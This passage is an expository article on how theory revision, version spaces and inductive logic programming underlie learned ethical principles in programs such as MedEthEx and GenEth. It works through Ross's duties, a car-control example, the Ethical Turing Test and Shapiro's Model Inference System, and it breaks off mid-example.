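# Theory revision and version spaces as precursors of machine-learned ethical principles

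## Learning rules from judged examples

Theory revision is the part of machine learning concerned with changing an existing, roughly correct set of rules to fit new examples, instead of learning a new set from scratch. A version space is the set of all rules, in some fixed language, that fit every example seen so far. Computer scientists developed both ideas between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, without ethics in mind. The ideas became relevant to ethics in the 2000s, when the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson began building programs that learn an ethical principle from cases that ethicists have already judged. Their field, machine ethics, studies how to make machines' own behavior ethically acceptable, rather than the ethics of how people use machines.

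The shared problem is how to revise a rule learned from judged examples. An ethicist judges a handful of cases, and a program writes a rule that fits all of them. If the rule gives the wrong answer for the next case the ethicist judges, the program has to change the rule, preferably while keeping the answers that were right.

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe an early program of this kind, MedEthEx, built for a single medical dilemma. A competent adult patient refuses a treatment, and the health care worker must accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. In their scoring scheme the dilemma can take 18 forms, and the program received verdicts on four. In one, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and the worker should accept the refusal. In another, a patient with incurable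 cancer refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer, and the worker should try again. MedEthEx produced a rule from the four verdicts that also gave the right answer on the other 14 forms. The rule is that the worker should challenge a decision that is not fully autonomous if the refusal would lead to any harm or to the loss of a large benefit.

The rule approved some combinations of harm, benefit and autonomy that were less favorable than any the program had received a verdict on. Anderson and colleagues defended these approvals only provisionally. Each one stands until a contrary verdict turns up, and then the program must modify the rule.

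### Ross's duties and the missing principle

MedEthEx takes its view of ethics from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) argued that no single feature makes all right acts right. A single act may both break a promise and relieve someone's distress. Each such feature gives rise to what Ross called a prima facie duty, which would settle what the agent ought to do if no other morally significant feature were present. He listed seven, without claiming that the list was complete: fidelity (keeping promises), reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence (not injuring others). He also argued that justice and self-improvement fall under beneficence, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts five basic duties.

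None of these duties overrides the others in every case. Ross thought it right to break a promise to meet a friend for a trivial purpose if doing so could prevent a serious accident. But a slight advantage does not justify breaking a promise. If keeping it would bring one person 1,000 units of good and breaking it would bring someone else 1,001, it should be kept. Ross held that non-maleficence is more stringent than beneficence and that fidelity usually outweighs beneficence, but he gave no general rule for comparing duties when they conflict, so his theory does not specify how much more good would justify breaking a promise.

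According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Rawls complained in 1971 that a theory without a way to weigh its principles is only "half a conception." Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, call this the "decision principle problem." They doubt that intuition can solve it, because people may have no intuition about a case, or may disagree, and they tend to stress whichever duty suits their own interests. Their remedy uses Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which generalizes from intuitions about particular cases, tests the generalization on further cases, and revises it where it fails. The ethicist supplies the intuitions, and a learning program generalizes from them.

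Ross would probably have objected, because he did not think there was a decision principle to discover. He wrote that "there is no principle by which we can draw the conclusion" from the several prima facie duties, and he compared the verdict to a judgment about the beauty of a poem, which nobody deduces from a list of the poem's merits and defects. He also held that the general duties were self-evident, like the axioms of arithmetic, while verdicts on particular acts were never more than probable opinion. A learning program instead takes the verdicts as given and treats the principle as a conjecture.

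Ross called the moral convictions of thoughtful people the data of ethics, comparable to sense perceptions in science, and he allowed that some must be rejected when they conflict with better ones. If he was right, whether a compact principle fits the data for a given kind of dilemma is at least partly an empirical question. MedEthEx is evidence that such a principle sometimes fits, though its dilemma was very small, with three duties and 18 forms, and its verdicts came from a field where ethicists agree more than usual.

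The most obvious decision principle, choosing the action with the higher weighted sum of duty scores, fails on the two medical cases above. MedEthEx scores each action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. The *duty differential* is the first action's score on a duty minus the alternative's, so it is negative when the first action satisfies the duty less.

In the antibiotic case, accepting the refusal scores 3 higher on respect for autonomy and 4 lower on both non-maleficence and beneficence. The verdict was to accept, so the weight on autonomy must be more than four thirds of the other two weights combined. In the chemotherapy case, trying again scores 2 higher on both non-maleficence and beneficence and 2 lower on autonomy. The verdict was to try again, so the weight on autonomy must be less than the other two combined. No positive weights satisfy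 both conditions. Anderson and colleagues had likewise concluded that weights cannot express how the duties relate, and used rules with thresholds instead.

### A toy example with two duties

Ross's appointment example shows how such rules work. It uses only two duties, fidelity and the relief of distress, and each action gets a score from −2 to +2 on both. The *profile* of a choice between two actions is its list of duty differentials. Here the profile is a pair, with fidelity first and relief second, and the learner receives no other description of the case.

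In the serious accident example, going to help scores −1 on fidelity and +2 on relief, while keeping the appointment scores +1 and −2. The ethicist prefers helping. Every such verdict yields one positive and one negative case. Subtracting the scores of the other action from those of the preferred one gives (−2, 4), a *positive case*, which is a profile that the principle must accept. Subtracting the other way round gives (2, −4), a *negative case*, which the principle must reject because accepting it would mean recommending the worse action.

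A *condition* is a lower bound on one differential, such as "relief is at least 1." A *clause* is a set of conditions that must all hold, and a *theory* is a set of clauses. The theory accepts a profile if at least one of its clauses does. (Logicians say "literal" for a condition and "covers" for "accepts.") With *f* for the fidelity differential and *r* for the relief differential, every theory in this little language has the form

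(*f* ≥ *a*₁ and *r* ≥ *b*₁) or (*f* ≥ *a*₂ and *r* ≥ *b*₂) or …

where a bound set at its lowest possible value, −4, imposes nothing and can drop out. The principles in Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, the paper on MedEthEx's more general successor, have this same form with more duties.

A theory is *complete* if it accepts every positive case and *consistent* if it accepts no negative case. After the accident, the single condition that relief is at least 1 makes the theory both complete and consistent.

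In the next case, the promise is the same, but the person in need is a passer-by who would like help with a suitcase. Keeping the promise scores +1 on fidelity and 0 on relief, while helping scores −1 and +1. This time the ethicist prefers keeping the promise, so the new positive case is (2, −1) and the new negative case is (−2, 1). The old rule wrongly rejects the positive case and accepts the negative one.

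The theory accepts the negative case (−2, 1). A theory with this fault is too strong, or too general, and the learner must *specialize* it so that it accepts fewer profiles. Raising the bound on relief from 1 to 2 is enough to exclude this case.

It also rejects the positive case (2, −1). A theory with this fault is too weak, or too specific, and the learner must *generalize* it so that it accepts more. Lowering the bound on relief will not do, since any bound low enough to let in −1 would let in the negative case (−2, 1) again. The theory needs another clause. "Fidelity is at least 1" accepts (2, −1), but it also accepts (2, −4), the negative case left over from the accident, so it needs a further condition to keep that profile out. One theory that results is

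*r* ≥ 2, or (*f* ≥ 1 and *r* ≥ −3).

| Profile (fidelity, relief) | Kind of case | Old rule: *r* ≥ 1 | Revised theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 4) | positive | accepts | accepts |
| (2, −4) | negative | rejects | rejects |
| (2, −1) | positive | rejects | accepts |
| (−2, 1) | negative | accepts | rejects |

The revised theory is complete and consistent, but both terms refer only to the cases judged so far. When a need is of middling size, helping might have the profile (−2, 3). The theory accepts this profile because relief is at least 2. It also accepts the other action's profile, the mirror image (2, −3), through the clause about fidelity, and so it recommends both actions. Moving the two bounds on relief to 3 and −2 removes the clash and fits the four cases just as well, so both theories belong to the version space.

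### From general to specific

Specializing and generalizing are moves within an ordering of theories. One theory is *more general* than a second if it accepts every profile that the second accepts and more; the second is then *more specific*. Lowering a bound, dropping a condition or adding a clause never shrinks the set of accepted profiles, and the reverse changes never enlarge it. The theory that accepts everything is at the top of the ordering, and the theory with no clauses, which accepts nothing, is at the bottom. Many pairs of theories are not comparable. For example, "relief is at least 2" and "fidelity is at least 1" each accept profiles that the other rejects.

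Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, define the ordering by logical consequence (a theory is more general than whatever follows from it), which gives the same ordering for principles of this simple form. They also explain how one failed test lets a learner rule out a whole set of theories without examining them. If a theory misses a positive case, so does every specialization of it, and if it accepts a negative case, so does every generalization.

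The reduction in search matters even in a small language. With two duties and differentials from −4 to 4, there are 81 possible clauses and 48,620 theories that differ in which profiles they accept. A computer could try them all, but each additional duty enormously increases the number of possibilities. Some learners start from the examples and generalize, while others, including GenEth, start from the theory that accepts everything and specialize.

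### The field and its history

Learners of this sort belong to inductive logic programming, a field named in 1991 that Muggleton and De Raedt describe as the intersection of inductive learning and logic programming. The learner receives positive and negative examples, along with background knowledge written as rules and facts. It then looks for additional rules that, combined with the background knowledge, imply all the positive examples and contradict none of the negative ones.

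In their introductory example, the learner has a rule that a grandfather is the father of a parent, and the facts that Henry is Jane's father and that Jane is the mother of John and Alice. It also has the examples that Henry is grandfather to John and Alice, but no definition of "parent." Adding the rule that a mother is a parent lets the learner derive both examples.

GenEth needs little of this machinery. Its cases are flat lists of numbers with no relations between individuals, and Anderson and Anderson doubt that ethical principles require anything richer. They chose inductive logic programming because it can learn from few examples and because people can read the resulting clauses and trace each one back to the cases that produced it.

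In *Induction of Logic Programs*, Quinlan and Cameron-Jones sort the field's systems into two families, successive revision and separate-and-conquer. A successive-revision system takes the examples one at a time and repairs its theory when it gets one wrong. To find the faulty part, it may use an *oracle*, someone who answers its questions truthfully (in machine ethics, the ethicist). A separate-and-conquer system takes all the examples together, finds a clause that accepts some positive cases and no negative ones, sets those positive cases aside, and repeats until no positive cases remain.

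Separate-and-conquer systems have proved orders of magnitude faster than successive revision, which in practice is limited to small numbers of carefully chosen examples. This is a serious drawback for most applications, but much less of one in ethics, where ethicists agree on few verdicts.

The main steps were spread over more than forty years. In 1970 Gordon Plotkin published a way to compute the least general clause that covers a given set of clauses. According to Sammut's *The Origins of Inductive Logic Programming*, this work had a profound influence many years later. Tom Mitchell introduced version spaces in 1977. Ehud Shapiro's Model Inference System followed in 1981, with a proof that it would eventually learn the target theory. Ross Quinlan's FOIL (1990) made the search from general to specific far more efficient. Between 1991 and 1995 Bradley Richards and Raymond Mooney developed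 FORTE, a system for revising whole theories of interdependent clauses. MedEthEx applied inductive logic programming to a medical dilemma in 2006, and in 2014 GenEth extended the approach to dilemmas in any domain.

In the GenEth paper, Anderson and Anderson cite a textbook on inductive logic programming, but not Mitchell, Shapiro or FORTE. These earlier works are precursors in that they addressed the same task, but no borrowing from them is documented. Researchers still work on this task outside machine ethics. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with safety rules that experts wrote for AI agents and uses inductive logic programming to revise them when they conflict with users' verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe".

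## How GenEth turns verdicts into a principle

MedEthEx, the 2006 program for patients who refuse treatment, used most of GenEth's method on a smaller problem. Its dilemma involves the duties of non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. (Anderson and colleagues left out justice, the fourth principle in the biomedical ethics textbook they followed.) Going without the treatment can cause the patient no harm, some harm or severe harm, and the patient can lose no benefit, some benefit or a large benefit. The refusal is either fully autonomous or not. The dilemma therefore has 18 forms (3 × 3 × 2), and the table shows the four for which the program had verdicts.

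| Refused treatment | Verdict | Profile (non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy) | Clause that the program learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, for religious reasons | accept | (−4, −4, 3) | autonomy ≥ 3 |
| Relief for the symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumor | accept | (0, −2, 2) | non-maleficence ≥ −1, beneficence ≥ −3, autonomy ≥ −1 |
| Chemotherapy, because the patient denies having cancer | try again | (2, 2, −2) | non-maleficence ≥ 1, autonomy ≥ −2 |
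| Removal of a large facial growth, apparently out of depression | try again | (0, 4, −2) | beneficence ≥ 3, autonomy ≥ −2 |

Every clause except the last accepts combinations that had no verdict. The antibiotic clause accepts the other eight fully autonomous refusals. Its bound has to be 3 because a bound of 2 would also accept the mirror images of the chemotherapy and surgery cases. The chemotherapy clause accepts five more combinations and the rumor clause accepts one, which accounts for all 14.

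Anderson and colleagues picture a clause as a box in a three-dimensional grid of 729 profiles. Part of the box holds profiles at least as favorable on every duty as the training case, and accepting those is common sense. But most of the boxes also include profiles that are less favorable on some duty, as far as the negative cases allow, and Anderson and colleagues call this part speculative. They also point out that other sets of boxes would fit the same verdicts, and that their program is biased toward clauses that constrain few duties.

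### A principle as a list of lower bounds

GenEth keeps clauses of this kind but has no fixed list of duties. Anderson and Anderson wanted a program that would work in any domain, so the ethicist supplies the vocabulary along with the cases.

The basic unit is a *feature*, something ethically relevant that an action involves, such as harm or respect for autonomy. An integer gives the degree to which the feature is present or, if negative, absent. Every feature comes with a *duty* either to maximize or to minimize it. For a duty to maximize, the degree of satisfaction equals the degree of the feature; for a duty to minimize, the sign flips. An *action* is then simply a list of duty scores, and a *case* is the profile of differentials between two actions. A *principle* is a test on profiles:

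*p*(*a*₁, *a*₂) is true if

(Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁,₁ and … and Δ*d*ₘ ≥ *v*₁,ₘ) or … or (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*ₙ,₁ and … and Δ*d*ₘ ≥ *v*ₙ,ₘ).

Here Δ*d*ᵢ is the differential for duty *i*, each bracket is a clause, and each *v* is a lower bound. If the test is true, action *a*₁ is ethically preferable to *a*₂. The program stores the principle as rows of bounds, one row per clause.

GenEth infers from the verdict whether a feature is something to maximize or to minimize. If the feature is present in the preferred action or absent from the other one, the duty is to maximize it. In the opposite situation, the duty is to minimize it. This can't be the full procedure because, taken literally, it would produce a duty to minimize respect for the driver's autonomy if an ethicist began with a case in which the car rightly overrides the driver. In the published example, all the duties are duties to maximize, as one would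 expect.

### Six verdicts about a car

That example concerns a car with an automated control system. The driver is speeding, drifting out of the lane or about to hit something, and the system must either take control or leave the driver alone. The system's five duties are to prevent collisions, stay in the lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep within the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. The profiles below list the differentials in that order. Higher numbers are better even for collisions and harm, because the duties are to prevent them.

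| Case | Situation | Preferred action | Profile (collision, lane, autonomy, speed, harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Object ahead; the driver moves into a clear lane | leave alone | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3 | The driver is speeding to get a passenger to a hospital | leave alone | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| 4 | Bale of hay ahead, a vehicle close behind; the driver starts to brake | take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
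| 5 | The driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6 | Person ahead, no room to change lanes; the driver has not braked | take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

In Case 4, for instance, taking control scores −1 on collision and 2 on harm, presumably because the car would hit the hay but the vehicle behind would not ram it. Leaving the driver alone scores −2 on both, so the differences are 1 and 4.

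The program starts with a single clause whose bounds are all at their minimum, so it accepts every case. It raises the bounds until the clause rejects every negative case. If the clause then also rejects some positive cases, the program adds another clause with minimum bounds and raises them until the new clause rejects every negative case but still accepts at least one of the remaining positive cases. It sets the newly accepted cases aside and repeats the process until no positive cases remain.

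Case 1 involves only collision, lane and autonomy, with differentials from −2 to 2. The positive and the negative case differ only in autonomy, and raising that bound by one step is enough. The principle after Case 1 is

> autonomy ≥ −1.

This accepts the negative version of Case 2, (0, −2, 2), so the clause needs a bound on lane as well. It still rejects the positive version, in which taking control costs 2 on autonomy. A clause for that case has to leave autonomy unconstrained and rely on lane. The principle after Case 2 is

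> (lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1), or lane ≥ 1.

Case 3 adds speed and harm to the vocabulary. When the program runs again, it produces the same principle, which gives the correct verdict in the hospital case without including speed or harm.

Case 4 widens the range of differentials for collision and harm to between −4 and 4. The existing principle gets the new case wrong in both directions. It rejects taking control, and it accepts leaving the driver alone because that respects autonomy and makes no difference to lane-keeping. The new run needs three clauses, and the principle after Case 4 is

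> lane ≥ 1, or (lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −3), or collision ≥ 1.

The bound of −3 on harm is the loosest that still excludes the −4 in the negative version of Case 4. It's far too loose for Case 6, where a person is in front of the car and the driver isn't braking. This principle recommends leaving the driver alone in both Case 6 and Case 5.

After all six cases GenEth arrived at five clauses, joined by "or":

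| Clause | Positive cases it accepts |
|---|---|
| lane ≥ 1 | 2 |
| collision ≥ 1 | 4 |
| harm ≥ 1 | 3, 4, 6 |
| speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1 | 5 |
| lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 and speed ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −1 | 1 |

The paper's own text swaps the clauses for Cases 1 and 5. In Anderson and Anderson's paraphrase of the result, staying in one's lane is important, the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be speeding to save a life. The condition "harm ≥ −1" in the speed clause supplies that exception. The program's interface draws a graph that links each clause to its cases.

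### Starting over at every case

In Anderson and Anderson's step-by-step account, GenEth starts again from the most general principle at each new case and relearns the principle from all the cases so far. It did this even for Case 3, which the existing principle already handled. The increments in their phrase "incrementally specializes" are therefore the small rises in the bounds during a single run, rather than edits to the old principle after each new verdict.

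This makes GenEth a separate-and-conquer learner like FOIL, which Quinlan (1990) introduced in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*. FOIL starts each clause with no conditions and adds them one at a time until the clause covers no negative cases. GenEth raises bounds instead, which is much the same because a bound at its lowest value imposes no condition. The search does not use the old principle, so nothing in the method limits how far a new principle departs from it.

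With six cases, starting over takes almost no work, and no clause is kept merely because it was there before. But the greedy, clause-by-clause search can produce unnecessarily long results, which *Refining Complete Hypotheses in ILP* (1999) lists among the typical problems of this kind of search. The driving principle is an example. Its collision clause accepts only case 4, which the harm clause also accepts, so the principle would still be complete and consistent without the collision clause. FOIL has a final step that removes such redundant clauses, but GenEth's published steps include nothing similar.

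Four clauses are also the minimum. A clause that accepts two of Cases 1, 2, 5 and 6 must have bounds no higher than the lower of the two values on each duty. For every pair, these lower values are (0, 0, −2, 0, 0), which is the negative version of Case 1. The clause would therefore accept that negative case too, so each of the four cases needs its own clause.

### Choices that nobody has judged

The redundant clause causes no errors on the six cases, but it enlarges the set of other profiles that the principle accepts. That set is large by design, so that the principle can provisionally cover new cases. GenEth searches for what Anderson and Anderson call a "most general specification," a principle no more specific than the verdicts require.

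In all six cases, taking control scores 2 lower on autonomy than leaving the driver alone. With that difference fixed, the other four differentials allow 9 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 3,645 combinations, many of which would never occur on a road. The final principle selects only one of the two actions in 1,070 of them, about 29 percent, and accepts both in the rest.

Suppose the driver leaves the lane to avoid hitting a person, and the system could steer the car back. If the scores follow the pattern of Cases 2 and 6, steering back has the profile (0, 2, −2, 0, −2), which the lane clause accepts. Leaving the driver alone has the same profile with its signs reversed, which the harm clause accepts. When a principle accepts each of two actions over the other, Anderson and Anderson treat them as equally preferable, and the system may choose either. Hardly anyone would consider these two actions equally preferable.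 A seventh verdict would correct the principle, and GenEth's help function can suggest what type of case might refine it further, but the mistake remains until someone enters the case.

Ranking more than two actions also poses a problem. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, describe a prototype that handles medication reminders on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. In their general scheme, a robot repeatedly sorts its possible actions by ethical preference as circumstances change, and carries out one from the top group. This sorting requires a transitive relation: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A must be at least as good as C. They describe a principle as defining such a relation.

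Learning from cases doesn't guarantee this, and the driving principle lacks it. Take three actions that differ only in their scores on lane and harm:

- A scores 0 on lane and −2 on harm.
- B scores −1 on lane and 2 on harm.
- C scores 0 on lane and 1 on harm.

The principle accepts A over B, because A is one point better on lane, and B over C, because B is one point better on harm. But it rejects A over C, because A is no better on lane and three points worse on harm. This intransitivity causes no problem in the driving dilemma, which has only two actions, but a robot with a dozen possible actions could rank them differently depending on which pairs it compares.

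### Weights, trees and support vector machines

A weighted sum of differentials would avoid both problems, because it is always transitive and accepts both actions only when they tie. The Andersons' earlier program, Jeremy, used a sum to apply hedonistic act utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one with the greatest net pleasure). It multiplied the estimated pleasure for each person by its likelihood and added up the results. The Andersons gave up that theory because it can permit violating one person's rights for a greater total. They rejected weights for duties because of the medical dilemma, where no positive weights fit the verdicts on both the antibiotic and the chemotherapy.

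The GenEth paper relies on that earlier result and offers no new argument against weights for driving. The driving cases wouldn't support one, since weights of 1 for collision, autonomy and speed and 2 for lane and harm reproduce all six verdicts. These weights also give a sensible answer when a driver swerves to avoid a person. Steering back scores 4 − 2 − 4 = −2, so the system should leave the driver alone. Many other weights fit the six cases equally well. Still, the simpler method would have worked on the published example, and arguably better on untested choices. The argument for clauses has to rest on dilemmas like the medical one and on the explanations that clauses make possible.

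(Not everyone has noticed that the Andersons rejected weights. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, a survey with a proposal of its own, describe MedEthEx as choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum of duties. The program's clauses contain no weights.)

Anderson and Anderson compare GenEth's principle with a rule extracted from a decision tree, which classifies a case through a sequence of yes-or-no tests. They report that the tree's rule for the same driving cases accepts fewer examples outside the training set, whichever criterion is used to choose the tests, and is harder to read. The objection about readability has some force. But accepting more examples is an advantage only if the additional acceptances are right, and GenEth's principle accepts 71 percent of the possible choices in both directions, so many of them can't be much use.

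Support vector machines separate positive from negative cases with a boundary that can be curved. They handle non-linear data well, but a person can learn almost nothing from the model about why it reached a verdict. Some methods extract rules from the model afterward, but Anderson and Anderson object that these may require setting aside some training cases, which is a problem when ethicists agree on so few, and that the extracted rules may overlap or leave gaps. GenEth's own clauses also overlap, as Case 4 shows.

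Dyoub and colleagues favor inductive logic programming for much the same reasons: it needs few examples and produces readable rules. Because ethical rules are default rules, which tolerate exceptions, they propose combining learned rules with a logic language that can express "unless." GenEth's language can't express "unless" directly, so it has to represent every exception as another lower bound, like the condition on harm in the speed clause.

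### What the authors knew of earlier work

The GenEth paper names three precursors. For inductive logic programming, it cites the textbook by Nada Lavrač and Sašo Džeroski. It credits Alan Bundy and Fiona McNeill with inspiring a vocabulary that grows and shrinks with the cases. They had argued in 2006 that AI systems should be able to change their own representations. The paper also cites Ross Quinlan's 1986 article, both for decision trees and for its objection to describing objects by a fixed list of attributes, to which the Andersons reply that their own list isn't fixed.

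That last citation may be a slip. The paper describes the argument as part of a defense of predicate logic, and an article on decision trees is an unlikely place to find one. Quinlan's 1990 paper on FOIL would fit much better, since it extends attribute-based learning to first-order logic. If the Andersons meant that paper, they knew FOIL at first hand, and FOIL would be the closest thing to a documented model for GenEth's search. The 1990 paper cites Ehud Shapiro's work of 1981 and 1983 on inferring theories from facts and debugging programs, so Shapiro's connection to GenEth would be indirect, through Quinlan.

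This and the textbook are both possible routes of influence, but neither shows that the Andersons considered Shapiro's method and decided against it. Anyone who learned the subject from systems like FOIL would naturally have chosen to start from scratch.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson devised an Ethical Turing Test to evaluate the learned principles. Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether its answers can pass for a person's. In the Andersons' version, an ethicist and the machine respond to the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's.

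The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered them, including the project's own. Of their 140 answers, 123 agreed with the system, or 88 percent. The project's ethicist agreed every time. The four outside ethicists disagreed on three, three, four and seven questions, so 95 of their 112 answers agreed, or 85 percent.

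Of the 28 questions, 17 (about 60 percent) were training cases. A complete and consistent principle reproduces its training verdicts by construction, so on those questions the test measured whether other ethicists share the verdicts that went into the program. That is worth knowing, but only the remaining 11 questions provide evidence of how well the program generalizes.

Two of the 11 came from the driving domain, and one of these concerned a driver mildly exceeding the speed limit. If the scores for speed are the same as in Case 3 but no life is at stake, taking control has the profile (0, 0, −2, 2, 0). The speed clause accepts this profile and no clause accepts its reverse, so the system takes over the car. The ethicist's verdict in Case 5 concerned *greatly* exceeding the limit, with a differential of 4. But GenEth had raised the clause's bound on speed only to 1, because this was enough,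 together with the condition on harm, to exclude every negative case.

According to Anderson and Anderson, none of the 17 dissenting answers was a majority opinion, and they take this as evidence of a consensus on all 28 questions. The dissents fell on 11 questions, with at most two on any one, so six questions must have had two dissenters and five had one. The project's ethicist never dissented, so on the six questions with two dissenters, the four outside ethicists split evenly and the project's ethicist supplied the majority. That even split looks a lot like genuine disagreement, and the Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree.

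The ethicists disagreed most about refusal of treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx had addressed. Anderson and colleagues had chosen medicine in 2006 partly because ethicists agree more there than in other areas of applied ethics. In 2014 the Andersons explained the disagreement by saying that this dilemma is unusually sensitive and less likely to be given to an autonomous system. They also expected that rewording the questions to bring out the relevant features would improve the score. They may be right, because the ethicists read a description in ordinary language while the program works from a profile, and some of the dissenters may have had different features in mind. But rewording a question until the ethicists agree with the system would also make the test easier to pass.

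A broader objection is to the comparison with Turing. *A Lesson From AI* (Wright, 2022) summarizes a paper by Gonzalo Génova, Valentín Moreno Pelayo and M. Rosario González Martín, which argues that ethics is not an imitation game. Matching the experts is good evidence that a principle is correct only to the extent that the experts are right, and a mistake that all five shared would have raised the score. The Andersons could answer that their method takes the ethicists' consensus as its data, so testing it against other ethicists is the natural check. That answer is fair as long as we treat a high score as evidence that ethicists agree and have separate reasons to trust their agreement.

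## How Shapiro's Model Inference System finds and replaces a false clause

When Ehud Shapiro's Model Inference System makes an error, it looks for a clause that caused the error and replaces only that clause. GenEth, which is more than thirty years newer, discards its whole principle when a new case arrives, including clauses that had nothing to do with the error. *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts* (Shapiro, 1981) bases the system's method on Karl Popper's view of science as a series of conjectures and refutations.

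The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that a failed prediction counts against a whole group of assumptions without showing which of them is wrong. The same problem arises when a theory in Shapiro's system is refuted, and the system finds the false clause by asking further questions.

### The model inference problem

In this setting, a *model* determines whether each statement of a certain kind is true or false. The learner has no direct access to the model. It receives a stream of facts, each a statement paired with its truth value, and must find a finite theory that implies exactly the true statements.

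The example that van der Laag and Nienhuys-Cheng, in *Subsumption and Refinement in Model Inference*, use is addition. One fact might be that 2 + 1 = 3 is true, another that 1 + 0 = 0 is false. No finite list of such facts covers addition, but two clauses do:

- *x* + 0 = *x*.
- If *x* + *y* = *z*, then *x* + (*y* + 1) = *z* + 1.

For GenEth, the unknown model would be the right verdict on every possible profile. The facts are the positive and negative cases, and the theory is the principle.

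Shapiro's main loop looks like this:

```
theory    ← {the most general clause}
discarded ← {}
for each new fact:
    store the fact
    until the theory agrees with every stored fact:
        if the theory implies a false statement (too strong):
            find a false clause and move it to discarded
        if the theory misses a true statement (too weak):
            add refinements of discarded clauses
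```

A *refinement* of a clause is a more specific version of it. Shapiro's system starts, as GenEth does, with a clause so general that it implies everything, but from then on it edits the theory it already has.

The Model Inference System takes examples one at a time but must keep them all, since a new clause may conflict with any of them. Wogulis (1994), in *An Approach to Repairing and Evaluating First-Order Theories Containing Multiple Concepts*, therefore regards the system as incremental only in a limited sense. The system also never proposes a theory again after eliminating it.

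### Tracing a false conclusion to a false clause

If a theory implies something false, there is a proof of the false statement, and at least one clause in that proof must be false. *Contradiction backtracing* walks down the proof to find one. Consider a small theory about Ross's promise to meet a friend:

1. Break the promise if the need is serious and the promise is minor.
2. A need is serious if someone asks for help.
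3. A promise is minor if it concerns a social meeting.

This theory has two layers, because clauses 2 and 3 define terms that clause 1 uses. Now a passer-by asks for help with a suitcase. The theory concludes that the agent should break the promise, but the ethicist's verdict is to keep it. Backtracing then goes as follows:

- Start at the false conclusion. Clause 1 derived it from two intermediate facts, that the need is serious and that the promise is minor.
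- Ask the ethicist whether the need is serious. The ethicist says no.
- Move down to clause 2, which derived this false fact. Its only condition is that someone asks for help, and the description of the case confirms it.
- Clause 2 therefore has a true condition and a false conclusion. It is false, and the system discards it.

If the ethicist had called the need serious, the system would next have asked whether the promise is minor. "No" would have shown that clause 3 was false, and "yes" would have shown that clause 1 was. Two questions are enough to identify which of the three clauses is false.

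The walk always finds a false clause. It moves only from a false fact to another one below it, and since the proof is finite, it must reach a false fact that rests entirely on true ones. It stops at the first false clause it finds, so if clause 3 is also false, a later verdict would have to reveal it.

The number of questions depends on where the system starts. In Shapiro's simplest strategy, it works upward from the bottom of the proof and, as Wogulis explains, may have to ask about every step. In a better strategy, it asks about an intermediate fact whose own proof makes up about half of the whole. If the fact is true, the system can ignore that half, and if the fact is false, that half contains a fault. In a proof with *n* steps and at most *b* branches at each step, this takes on the order of *b* log *n* questions. For a single chain of 1,000 intermediate facts, the system needs about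 ten questions instead of as many as 1,000.

All of these strategies need an oracle who knows what every concept in the theory is supposed to mean. A programmer can reasonably be expected to know this, and backtracing had its main influence in programming, where it is called algorithmic debugging. The programmer tells the debugger whether certain intermediate results are right, and the debugger uses the answers to locate a faulty piece of code. *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (Caballero, Riesco and Silva, 2017) describes versions for functional and object-oriented programs and for database queries. Some debuggers also accept "don't know", to spare the user difficult questions. Even so, the survey found that the technique had not spread from universities to industry.

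### Refinement operators and the flaw in ρ0

Discarding a false clause often leaves the theory too weak. The system then needs a *refinement operator*, a rule that lists the slightly more specific versions of a clause. In first-order logic, the operator can make two variables the same, replace a variable with a more definite term, or add a condition.

*Model Inference Using Bidirectional Refinements* (Kawasaki, Shinohara and Arikawa, 1990) gives a chain of five refinements for a program that joins two lists. The chain starts from the contradiction, which implies everything. In the next theory, joining any two lists can give any list. In the last, joining the empty list to *Y* gives *Y*, and if joining *X* to *Y* gives *Z*, this remains true after adding the same element to the front of both *X* and *Z*.

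A chain like this exists for every target only if the operator is *complete*. Van der Laag and Nienhuys-Cheng distinguish two strengths of completeness. A weakly complete operator can reach every clause in the language from the most general one. A strongly complete operator can also get from any clause to every more specific clause. Without weak completeness, the system could discard false clauses forever without reaching the clause it needs. Strong completeness matters more for revision, which starts from clauses that are already fairly specific.

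Shapiro claimed weak completeness for an operator called ρ0, and two of his lemmas together implied strong completeness. In 1992 van der Laag and Nienhuys-Cheng showed that it has neither. The trouble comes from a sensible economy. Two clauses can differ in wording and still be equivalent, so ρ0 considers only *reduced* clauses, which have no redundant parts. One of their counterexamples, with everyday words in place of the symbols, is this pair:

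- *x* is trustworthy if *x* has helped Ann.
- *x* is trustworthy if *x* has helped Ann, *y* has helped *z*, and *z* has helped *y*.

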